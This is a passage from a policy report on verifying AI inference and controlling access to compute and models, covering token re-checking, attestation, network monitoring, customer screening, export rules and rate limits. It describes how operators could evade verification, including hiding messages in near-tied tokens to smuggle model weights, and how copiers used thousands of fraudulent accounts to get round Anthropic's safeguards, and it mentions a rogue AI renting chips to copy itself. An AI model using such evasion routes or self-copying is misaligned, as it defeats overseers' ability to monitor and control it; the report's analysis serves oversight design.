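Their own method avoids most of this problem by giving the model the operator's answer so far and checking only the next token. With the same random seed, more than 98% of tokens matched. For the rest, the method measured how far the operator's token fell short of the one the verifier expected, so a token the model would hardly ever choose counts for much more than a near-tie.

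Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, producing about a million tokens in each of nine set-ups. One dishonest change they tested was 4-bit quantization, which stores parameters less precisely to save money. The method scored above 0.999 at detecting it within 300 tokens, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. A subtler change, storing the model's intermediate results in 8-bit form, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A simple average of the scores could reliably detect a small increase in randomness in the largest model when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the operator, but not when the honest outputs came from a mixture of chip types.

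The operator can also save a compressed "fingerprint" of the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and colleagues used fingerprints to detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens. The fingerprints added less than one byte of data per token in easy cases and about seven in a hard one. *TOPLOC* (2025), an earlier fingerprinting method, detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its own experiments. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single fixed cut-off fails on small changes such as quantization. When they set the cut-off separately for each model, TOPLOC's fingerprints worked well against 4-bit quantization.

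Valid fingerprints don't prove that inference really happened, because an operator could write any text, run it through the declared model once and save the resulting fingerprints. Checking the tokens against a shared seed provides better evidence, because the seed leaves the operator almost no choice about the answer's content.

If a check catches only half of the false records, the verifier needs about twice as many checks for the same chance of finding one. If one record in 1,000 is false and 1% of honest records fail the check, a sample of 3,000 would contain about three false records and produce about 30 false alarms. The verifier would have to re-run the failures on the operator's exact type of chip and software before accusing the operator.

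Operators could instead make their systems give identical results every time. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates tokens normally, checks them under fixed conditions and goes back to correct any that differ. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software for exactly repeatable inference on a large model, supposedly with little loss of speed. A verifier with identical hardware could then demand an exact match, but Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical tests to remain necessary where operators use many kinds of chips and software.

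### Attestation from secure hardware

In attestation, the hardware reports what it ran, so nobody has to repeat the computation. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read. The operator loads a program that both sides have agreed on, along with secret inputs such as the model's parameters.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that the hardware then produces a signed document containing a measurement of the program and a hash of the input and output. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the measurement with the one it expects, and recomputes the hash. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the verifier should also check for a fresh one-time number, which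 stops the operator from reusing an old document.

Ansari rates attested inference "near-term", meaning it needs roughly two or three years of integration work. Nvidia documents the necessary features for its H100 and B200 chips, and Google's cloud rents out machines with this protection. But none of the four companies in the study (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offers attested inference through its model API. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology.

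A certificate for each answer would be more useful to an outsider. It would tie the answer to its input, the model's parameters and the state of the secure hardware. Ansari rates such certificates "requires R&D", or roughly five to ten years away, because academics have designed them but no company has put them into production. The closest existing products are the signatures that Anthropic and Google attach to a model's reasoning, but these signatures don't cover the whole process from input to answer.

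Rival governments would need much stronger assurance than commercial customers do. Attestation is only as reliable as the chip and its manufacturer, and a government may not trust a chip from a company in a rival country. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could hack today's versions of attestation. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found that, when the adversary is highly capable, there is no single way to be sure a chip is free of deliberate flaws.

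Attestation also covers only the chips that provide it, so an operator could present valid attestations from one rack while training a model on another. Baker and colleagues would therefore require "secure boot" throughout the site, so that every chip runs only approved system software. That software could log what the chip does.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier doesn't have to trust any hardware. The operator first publishes a commitment to its model, which works like a hash of the parameters. For each answer, the operator turns the model's calculations into a large system of equations and produces a proof that the committed model gives that answer. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the parameters or, if the operator wishes, the prompt.

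Proving a model's computation takes a very long time. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 1,000-token answer would take about a month, and proving a random sample of 3,000 such answers would take about 250 years. Another system needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation.

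Ansari rates these proofs "requires R&D" because they take far too much computation to use on a leading commercial model, although the mathematics works and researchers have demonstrated it on small models. Even a proof that took little computation would show only that a particular answer came from a particular model, so the verifier would still need to account for the rest of the chips' time.

### Recording network traffic

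Cankaya and colleagues propose watching the cables instead of the chips. Their design is a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world, which does three things to the traffic:

- It replaces parts of each data packet's header that could carry hidden messages, using random numbers that both sides help to generate.
- It releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
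- It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

Optical splitters, simple components that copy a light signal, let each side monitor the other's equipment without having to trust a processor that the other supplied.

The operator keeps the full traffic, and the verifier can later choose hashes and ask for the matching records to be re-run. Each hash must cover enough text to protect users' privacy. If it covered only one token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest grouping at least ten tokens in each hash.

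Storage is affordable even on pessimistic assumptions. A site with 100,000 chips, sending 200 million tokens a second in a wasteful format, would produce about 1.26 million terabytes of data a year. Hard drives to hold that much would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

The most serious leak is through the model's answers. Checks that re-run the inference have to tolerate small numerical differences, so an operator could encode a secret message by choosing between nearly tied tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. At a site with 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that is 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exactly repeatable inference would prevent most of this leakage.

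Nobody has yet built the device, which is meant to keep the results of training from leaving the site. It would not stop an operator from training a model there, and it would work only if guards and inspectors could rule out every other route, including radio signals and someone carrying out a hard drive.

Other measures could make secret training harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. At 2,000 tokens per chip per second and 200 bytes per token, a group running inference needs to send about 51 megabytes a second. If several groups trained a model with 70 billion parameters in the usual way, each would have to send about 140 gigabytes of updates at every step. That would take 46 minutes at the same speed, while an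 ordinary training step takes about a second. Newer training methods exchange data less often, so the limit may become less effective.

A power meter outside the operator's control could also help. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, such a meter detected at least 87% of training runs within a day, even against the best disguise tested.

### Agreements between rival states and undeclared sites

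Baker and colleagues consider rules on deployment as well as training. One deployment rule would require testing a model for its potential to spread weapons of mass destruction before it is widely deployed. A verifier would have to confirm that the model in the data centres is the one that passed the test, and could do so by re-running requests or using attestation.

They describe six kinds of evidence that states could combine: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think a determined state could probably get around the technical measures until researchers have made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

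The methods for checking a known data centre cannot find a secret one. To find secret data centres, the draft treaty in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, relies on tracking chips through the supply chain, mandatory reporting, intelligence, electricity records, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds infrared imaging, which can reveal a large data centre by its heat.

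Baker and colleagues point out that a state planning to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would detect 99% of violations at declared sites but only 40% of secret sites, the state will build a secret site, and better checks at the declared ones will hardly help.

The proposals cover only the use of thousands of chips for several months. That limit is reasonable for frontier training but leaves out a lot of inference. For example, 500 hidden chips generating 2,000 tokens per second each could run 20,000 software agents at 50 tokens per second each, or fewer if the agents work with long documents.

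## Screening customers who buy large amounts of inference

In customer screening, also called "know your customer" or KYC, the seller finds out who a customer is before the sale and keeps checking afterwards. This shows who a data centre ran a workload for, which proof of what it ran does not reveal. Banks have screened customers for decades, and the main proposals for AI borrow from banking rules. The checks suit a market with a few large buyers, and the market for training compute is much closer to that than the market for inference.

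### What banks do and how compute differs

American banks must identify their customers, assess the risk each one poses, keep monitoring their accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. When the customer is a company, the bank must also find its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it or own at least 25% of it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapt these duties for companies that rent out AI chips. Under their scheme, a provider would collect:

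- the customer's registration papers, tax number and list of directors
- the names, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of key staff and beneficial owners
- an outline of what the customer wants the chips for, and details of anyone it will sublet them to

The provider would check these details against government registers and sanctions lists. It would then watch for changes, such as usage that looks like training from a customer that said it would run a model. If a customer matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government, the provider would report the customer, and officials could order the provider to cut off access. Egan and Heim add that requiring every customer to be a real legal entity would also help stop a rogue AI system from renting chips to copy itself.

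Banks' checks on their customers have depended heavily on enforcement. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty for the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also in customers' efforts to avoid them. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring, which Congress has since made a crime. The system is also expensive. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion preventing financial crime in 2022.

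A compute provider has less information for screening customers than a bank does. The bank sees the amount, date and recipient of each payment, which is much of what an investigator needs. The compute provider knows how many chips a customer used but can't easily check what they were used for. Banks can also draw on an international system in which 166 financial intelligence units share information and an intergovernmental body lists countries with weak controls. Egan and Heim point out that AI has no established bodies for policing access to compute.

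### A trigger based on chip-hours

Egan and Heim would require full checks only for customers whose total computing use passes a threshold. They suggest starting at roughly the amount used in GPT-4's training run, which cost an estimated $50 million. Providers would calculate each customer's total from its bills. Providers would get warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would have to end its access at 100% if the checks were still incomplete.

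The proposal leaves inference out of its scope, but a count of chip-hours includes it anyway. An H100 running at its peak of 2 × 10^15 operations per second would take about 1.4 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. If the threshold were 10^25 operations and the provider assumed chips ran at peak speed, a company that rented 1,000 H100s only to run a chatbot would set off the warnings on days 29 and 47 and reach the threshold on day 58. A small firm with 50 chips would reach it in just over three years.

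For training, Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers will use either far less than the threshold or far more. Orders that large usually go through a sales team, so the provider knows about them in advance. Inference customers are harder to separate this way, because a successful product can grow month by month from a few chips to thousands. A better trigger for inference would be the number of chips a customer uses at once or its monthly spending, since neither rises just because a service has been running for a long time.

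### American rules for cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal was based on a January 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who rent American servers. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models. While the White House was drafting that order, Semafor wrote that if a company in the Middle East were building a large language model on Amazon's servers, such reporting would give the US government an early warning.

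The comment period for the proposed rule closed in April 2024, but the department does not appear to have issued a final version. The reports on training lost their basis when the October 2023 order was revoked in January 2025.

US policymakers have since concentrated on China. Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, because the Commerce Department had long treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, require licences for remote use of controlled chips and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate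 had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

Without the Act in place, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

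The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

Data centres and chip sellers must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects a seller to keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the seller must resolve the problem before going ahead. The rule also covers access through intermediaries. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February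 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS presents the rule as a way to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models, but the limit applies to computing capacity, whatever the chips are running. The only purpose-based exemption BIS highlights is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts. The capacity a Chinese company uses to run a chatbot therefore counts toward the limit just as the capacity it uses for training does. Below the limit, a company could still run about 30,000 software agents at the speeds assumed earlier.

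The rule adds up capacity within one data centre or across "linked" ones that share work as a single system. This probably makes it stricter for training than for inference, because separate copies of a model can answer requests at unconnected sites.

The rule is also a narrow screening measure. It covers where a customer and its owners are based but not what the customer intends to do, so a criminal group in a permitted country would pass.

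Its legal basis is disputed too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and that it supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now maintains that these rentals have been illegal since October 2023, when it banned exports of chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats that claim with open disbelief. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the rule may change.

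Nvidia has indicated that it won't sell chips to customers who rent more than half of their graphics processors to Chinese companies, according to CNBC reporting relayed by ABP Live. A large data centre could stay below that limit and still need a licence, because half of its chips would be far more than 750.

### Selling chips and selling access to a model

These measures were all designed for rented chips. A company that rents out chips has few large customers to check but usually can't see which model they run. A model provider can see that, but it may have millions of accounts, some of them opened by software. One threat Ansari lists is a Sybil attack, in which a user spreads requests across many false identities.

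If checking a customer as thoroughly as a bank checks a company cost $50, a provider with 10 million accounts would spend $500 million to check everyone. Checking only the 10,000 largest buyers would cost $500,000, but anyone willing to use many small accounts could easily avoid the checks. Egan and Heim suggest a tiered system for cloud companies, with simple identity checks for everyone and full investigations of the largest customers. Model providers could use the same approach, and could also make access to particular models or higher limits depend on the result.

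Resellers make screening harder. A company that builds a coding tool may buy access to a model in bulk and resell it to thousands of people who never deal with the model provider. The provider can require the reseller to check its own customers, much as BIS now expects chip sellers to examine a data centre's checks, but the provider then depends on the reseller's honesty. A cloud company that hosts the model may hold the customer records that the developer would need to spot a fraudulent buyer.

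Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that the company does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it describes as the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. The post doesn't specify what these applicants must now prove, so it is hard to judge how difficult the checks are to pass.

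### How three laboratories allegedly copied Claude

Anthropic published that post on 23 February 2026 to accuse three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Companies often distil their own models in this way. Anthropic's complaint was that the companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It reported these figures:

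| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate share | What it mainly sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding by software agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Agents' reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies |

The three figures add up to about 16.6 million, which fits Anthropic's total of "over 16 million". But they all come from Anthropic, and nobody seems to have checked them independently. Fortune (2026) and TechInformed repeated the totals from Anthropic's post, and TechInformed noted that none of the three companies had responded publicly when it published its article. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, and it used the case to argue for the export controls it already supported.

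If the figures are right, a customer can easily avoid a per-account threshold by spreading use across many accounts. The accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each. If an exchange used 5,000 tokens, at the illustrative price of $10 per million used earlier, the average account would have cost about $35 to run and the whole operation about $830,000. A rule requiring full checks for customers spending over $50,000 a month might well have caught a single account running the whole operation, but it would have missed an account of average size. Some accounts were much busier. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so these must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

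Identity checks at sign-up evidently did not stop these accounts. Many belonged to networks run by commercial services that resell access to Claude and other models. One such network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. The accounts were spread across Anthropic's own service and cloud companies' platforms, so blocking access through one left the others available.

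Anthropic had more success by linking accounts to each other. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Request metadata pointed to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people and behaviour on their own platforms. The content of the prompts also helped, because thousands of variations of one prompt aimed at the same narrow ability looked quite different from ordinary use.

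But linking accounts takes time and evidence, and the companies had already collected many answers by the time Anthropic acted. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while the copying was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Stricter identity checks could make linking more effective by making banned accounts more expensive to replace. If each false identity cost an extra $100, the average account in the earlier estimate would cost $135 instead of $35. The copier could save money by using fewer accounts more heavily, but a limit on each account's use would then be more likely to expose the copier.

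The case is weaker evidence that screening can catch other kinds of misuse. Training a model on another model's answers takes a great many requests, and Anthropic detected the copying because those requests were repetitive. Someone who wanted only a few dangerous answers would not leave that pattern. The case also doesn't show what share of copying campaigns Anthropic's methods can find, because the number it missed is unknown.

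### What screening costs

Egan and Heim expected their scheme to cost little because it would affect only a handful of customers at the largest providers. A lower threshold for inference would affect many more businesses, including small hosts of open-weight models that have no compliance department. Anthropic's stricter checks fall partly on students, security researchers and people starting companies, who often have few official documents to prove what they do.

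Screening will lead providers to refuse some honest customers. The possible warning signs in Egan and Heim's scheme include senior managers affiliated with research institutions in a "country of concern" and large data transfers to or from one. A university laboratory with Chinese partners or a start-up founded by immigrants could show these signs. Egan and Heim would have the provider report such a customer to the government, which would allow someone to review the case before cutting off access. It is unclear how serious the problem is, because there seem to be no public figures on how many legitimate customers AI providers turn away.

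Customers may also leave for providers with fewer checks. Egan and Heim warn that if the United States acts alone, customers who value privacy may move to countries with looser rules, which would weaken the American cloud industry over time. The new export rule reduces that risk for rented chips by covering controlled chips in data centres everywhere, but it can't prevent customers from choosing Chinese chips. Losing those customers would also mean losing a useful form of control, because a provider can shut off a customer's rented chips at any time, as Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*. For this reason, they opposed a complete ban on cloud access for Chinese companies and preferred targeted limits on the heaviest use.

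Even a strict provider can see only the inference that customers buy from it. A buyer who used 40% of the threshold at each of three providers would use 120% in total without triggering any provider's 50% warning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies coordination between providers as the main difficulty and rates customer checks "near-term", although a single provider could easily carry them out.

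Providers would have to share information to find such a buyer, but American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Egan and Heim want similar guidance for compute. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

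Anthropic already shares technical signs of copying with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. Sharing evidence about a known campaign exposes fewer innocent people's details than comparing whole customer lists. Either kind of sharing can spread mistakes, though. A customer wrongly refused by one provider can try another, but may have nowhere to go if every provider relies on the same warning. Any shared list would therefore need to let customers find out why they were refused and have errors corrected.

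## Rate limits, usage tiers and restricted model access

After checking a customer, a model provider can still control how much the customer uses and what the model will do for them. Rate limits control the amount by capping requests or tokens per minute, usually together with a cap on monthly spending. All four large providers that Ansari studied publish rate limits. Providers can also reserve certain models, or certain functions of a model, for approved customers. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI set up approval programmes for advanced cybersecurity work.

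### How a rate limit works

Anthropic uses a method called a token bucket, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. The customer's allowance is like water in a bucket that refills at a steady rate up to a fixed capacity. Each request takes some out, and the software refuses any request that needs more than the bucket holds. The refill rate sets the long-run limit and the capacity sets the largest burst, so:

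most a customer can use in *t* minutes = capacity + refill rate × *t*

The software vendor Morph describes Anthropic's buckets as holding one minute's allowance. With a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute, the bucket would hold 2 million tokens and refill at about 33,000 a second. A customer who had been idle could empty it by sending 20 requests of 100,000 tokens at once, and the next request of that size would have to wait three seconds. The customer could use 4 million tokens in the first minute, twice the stated limit, but only 122 million in the first hour, less than 2% above the 120 million that the limit implies. The burst may be smaller, since Anthropic warns that it might enforce 60 requests a minute as one per second.

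Anthropic sets separate limits for requests, input tokens and output tokens, and a customer who reaches any of them has to wait. Input that the system has already processed and stored usually doesn't count toward the input limit. If 80% of a customer's input is stored text, a limit of 2 million input tokens lets them send 10 million in total.

Both companies also limit how fast usage can grow. OpenAI's *Rate limits* advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to 40 million takes about two and a half hours.

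### What the tiers allow

Anthropic assigns each organisation to a tier based on its usage history and account standing. In December 2026 the standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 were:

| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 4,000 | 2 million | 400,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 5 million | 1 million |
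| Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 10 million | 2 million |

New customers may start in an Evaluation tier, whose lower limits Anthropic doesn't publish. Customers who need more than the Scale tier negotiate their own limits.

OpenAI's tiers depend on how much a customer has paid. A customer who has paid $5 can use up to $100 a month, and one who has paid $1,000 can use up to $200,000. *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* (Willison, 2025) gave the top tier's limit for GPT-5 as 40 million tokens a minute. A more recent guide by the software vendor Respan gives the same figure for OpenAI's flagship models, although its list of tiers doesn't match OpenAI's own.

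These limits have risen quickly, and no regulator had to approve the changes. Willison noted that Anthropic's highest tier allowed 2 million input tokens a minute in September 2025, which is now the Start tier's limit for most models. In May 2026, Ansari recorded limits ranging from 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute in the lowest tier to 4,000 requests and up to 10 million tokens in the highest.

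Even the top standard limit allows only a small amount of computing. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, 10 million input tokens a minute comes to:

(10^7 ÷ 60) × (2 × 10^11) ≈ 3.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s

Processing that many input tokens would take about 17 H100-equivalents at peak speed, or 20 with output tokens included. At 10% utilisation, the full load would take about 200. Most models have their own limit, so a customer who used all of Anthropic's listed models at once could send 88 million input tokens a minute, almost nine times as many.

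The spending cap is much tighter than the rate limit. At the illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the $200,000 cap buys 20 billion tokens, which a Scale customer running one model at the rate limit would use up in 28 hours. Serving those tokens over a month would take less than one H100 at peak speed. The largest customers must therefore be on negotiated terms that aren't public. For example, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month for cyber defence, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, which is 15 times what the cap would buy at this price.

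### What would make rate limits a tool of public oversight

Ansari treats rate limiting as a possible regulatory chokepoint, because providers can change how much inference customers do by changing a quota, without building new infrastructure. The technology is ready, but providers set today's limits to share out scarce capacity, prevent accidental overspending and stop abuse of their own service. OpenAI's example of abuse is someone flooding the API with requests to disrupt it. A criminal who uses the model at an ordinary pace would not reach the limit.

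To serve the public, a limit would need a legal basis and someone other than the provider to set it. A regulator could choose a level of use, for particular models or functions, above which the provider must review the customer, without having to set every quota. OpenAI already suggests that companies building on its models apply a hard cap or manual review to users who exceed a set amount.

The regulator would also need evidence for the threshold it chose. If tests showed that a model's success at planning cyberattacks rose steeply between 10 million and 50 million tokens per task, a review at 10 million would make sense. If success levelled off at 100,000 tokens, that review would come too late.

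Auditors would need to see the exceptions as well as the published limits, including which customers have negotiated terms and who approved them. They would also need to know whether several accounts belong to one buyer. They could check that the limits are enforced by exceeding them from test accounts.

A public scheme would need to give customers a way to challenge a decision, with written reasons, a deadline and a reviewer outside the company. At present, customers ask the company that made the decision to reconsider. Applicants rejected from Anthropic's cybersecurity programme can reapply after seven days, but the company may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

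### From structured access to restricted release

The idea of controlling what customers can do with a model predates these programmes. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers let people use AI systems without giving them the software. Developers would restrict how people use a system and prevent them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to get around the restrictions. Shevlane thought this would work best through cloud services, because software on a user's own machine is much harder to control.

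Anthropic applied a strict form of this idea to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities unveiled in April 2026. It gave access to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, and later expanded this to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a wider release needed safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

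Anthropic later began selling the same underlying model under two names. Fable is on general sale, with safeguards that block most cybersecurity work, and Mythos is for approved customers. In August, business customers also got access to Mythos 5 through a product that scans their code for flaws, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its other approval programme and created three tiers of access.

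OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. It introduced two tiers in August 2026, when many defenders were finding that leading models refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The lower tier, Blue, reduces refusals on some general models. The higher tier, Red, adds models trained for security work.

GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions are mostly limited to organisations approved for Red. Customers with only Blue get the standard version of Astra, with its usual refusals. A Blue user inside a Red-approved organisation can get fewer refusals on the original Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red itself. Some safeguards remain even with Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI released in November, requires further approval.

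### Conditions for entry

| Tier | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check; secure login; description of the work |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Proof of experience in security testing; staff background checks; company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems such as power grids; review with the US government |
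| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Review of identity, risk and intended use |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Similar review; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. A security-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a software flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent test report, contract or client reference.

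These conditions would keep out most casual criminals. A government's hackers could probably meet them by setting up a front company and waiting a year, so the provider also has to watch what approved customers do. Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data for this purpose. If an organisation exceeds its permitted number of users in the upper two tiers, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

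Both companies also restrict resale. Anthropic requires separate approval before a security firm can use the programme for its clients. In an approved managed service, the firm's staff operate Claude, and the client receives only work that the staff have reviewed.

### Evidence that the programmes work

Anthropic tested its tiers on a set of ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each challenge five times per tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports these results:

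| Access | Attempts the safeguards blocked | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50, at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The safeguards clearly distinguish between customers with different permissions. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the model's success rate with no safeguards as 67.6%, practically the same as Red Team's 68%. For tasks like these, Anthropic's protection after approving a Red Team customer comes from having chosen the right customer and monitoring what they do.

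The test was small, and Anthropic ran it on its own product. Each challenge was attempted five times, so all four Defense successes could have come from a single challenge. The results don't show how well the safeguards would work against an attacker who disguised an operation as a series of harmless requests.

There is more evidence that restricted models help defenders. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The 129,000 figure is itself rough because it comes from 33 reports by organisations that classified their findings differently. There is also no comparison with how many flaws the partners would have found using generally available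 models.

Outside organisations have checked some results from OpenAI's programme. In a review of 27 software projects by two EU cybersecurity bodies, the software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws found by AI models from OpenAI and other developers, and confirmed 95% of them as real. Poland's CERT Polska used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik, a maker of network routers, and confirmed that the company's fixes stopped attacks it had observed. These cases show that the models are useful for defence, but there seem to be no public estimates of how many attacks the restrictions have prevented.

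### What volume limits can slow

Volume limits work best against misuse that needs a lot of inference from one account. The 200 agents described earlier would cost $260,000 a month, so their operator would exceed the Scale tier's spending cap and have to ask Anthropic for a higher one. The limits on growth also give a provider's staff some time to notice a surge.

Copying a model also takes a great deal of inference. The alleged copying of Claude used about 83 billion tokens, based on the earlier estimate of 5,000 tokens per exchange. A copier with one Scale account would need just over four months to buy that many at the illustrative price. But a copier with about 1,660 Start accounts could buy them in one month without exceeding the $500 cap on each account, so the caps would slow a copier only if Anthropic linked the accounts.

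A volume limit would hardly affect a person who wants one harmful answer, because a 2,000-token answer uses 0.5% of a Start customer's output allowance for one minute. Even a task that generated 50 million output tokens would take only about two hours at the Start tier's limit and cost $500, which is the monthly cap. A cap low enough to stop that task would also stop ordinary coding agents.

Blocking particular functions is more useful here because a safeguard can refuse the first request. Blocking helps less if the person can get the answer elsewhere, for instance by running a weaker model for longer.

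### Rationing by wealth or favour

Critics can object that these systems let private companies decide who gets the most capable AI. Wealth clearly matters for ordinary use. Ord observes that customers with more money can now buy better performance, and that OpenAI charged ten times more for access to the model versions that use the most inference. Large businesses can also buy guaranteed capacity beyond their normal limits, according to OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers*. In 2025 a commenter on OpenAI's developer forum complained that the lowest paid tier had about a thousandth of the capacity of the highest.

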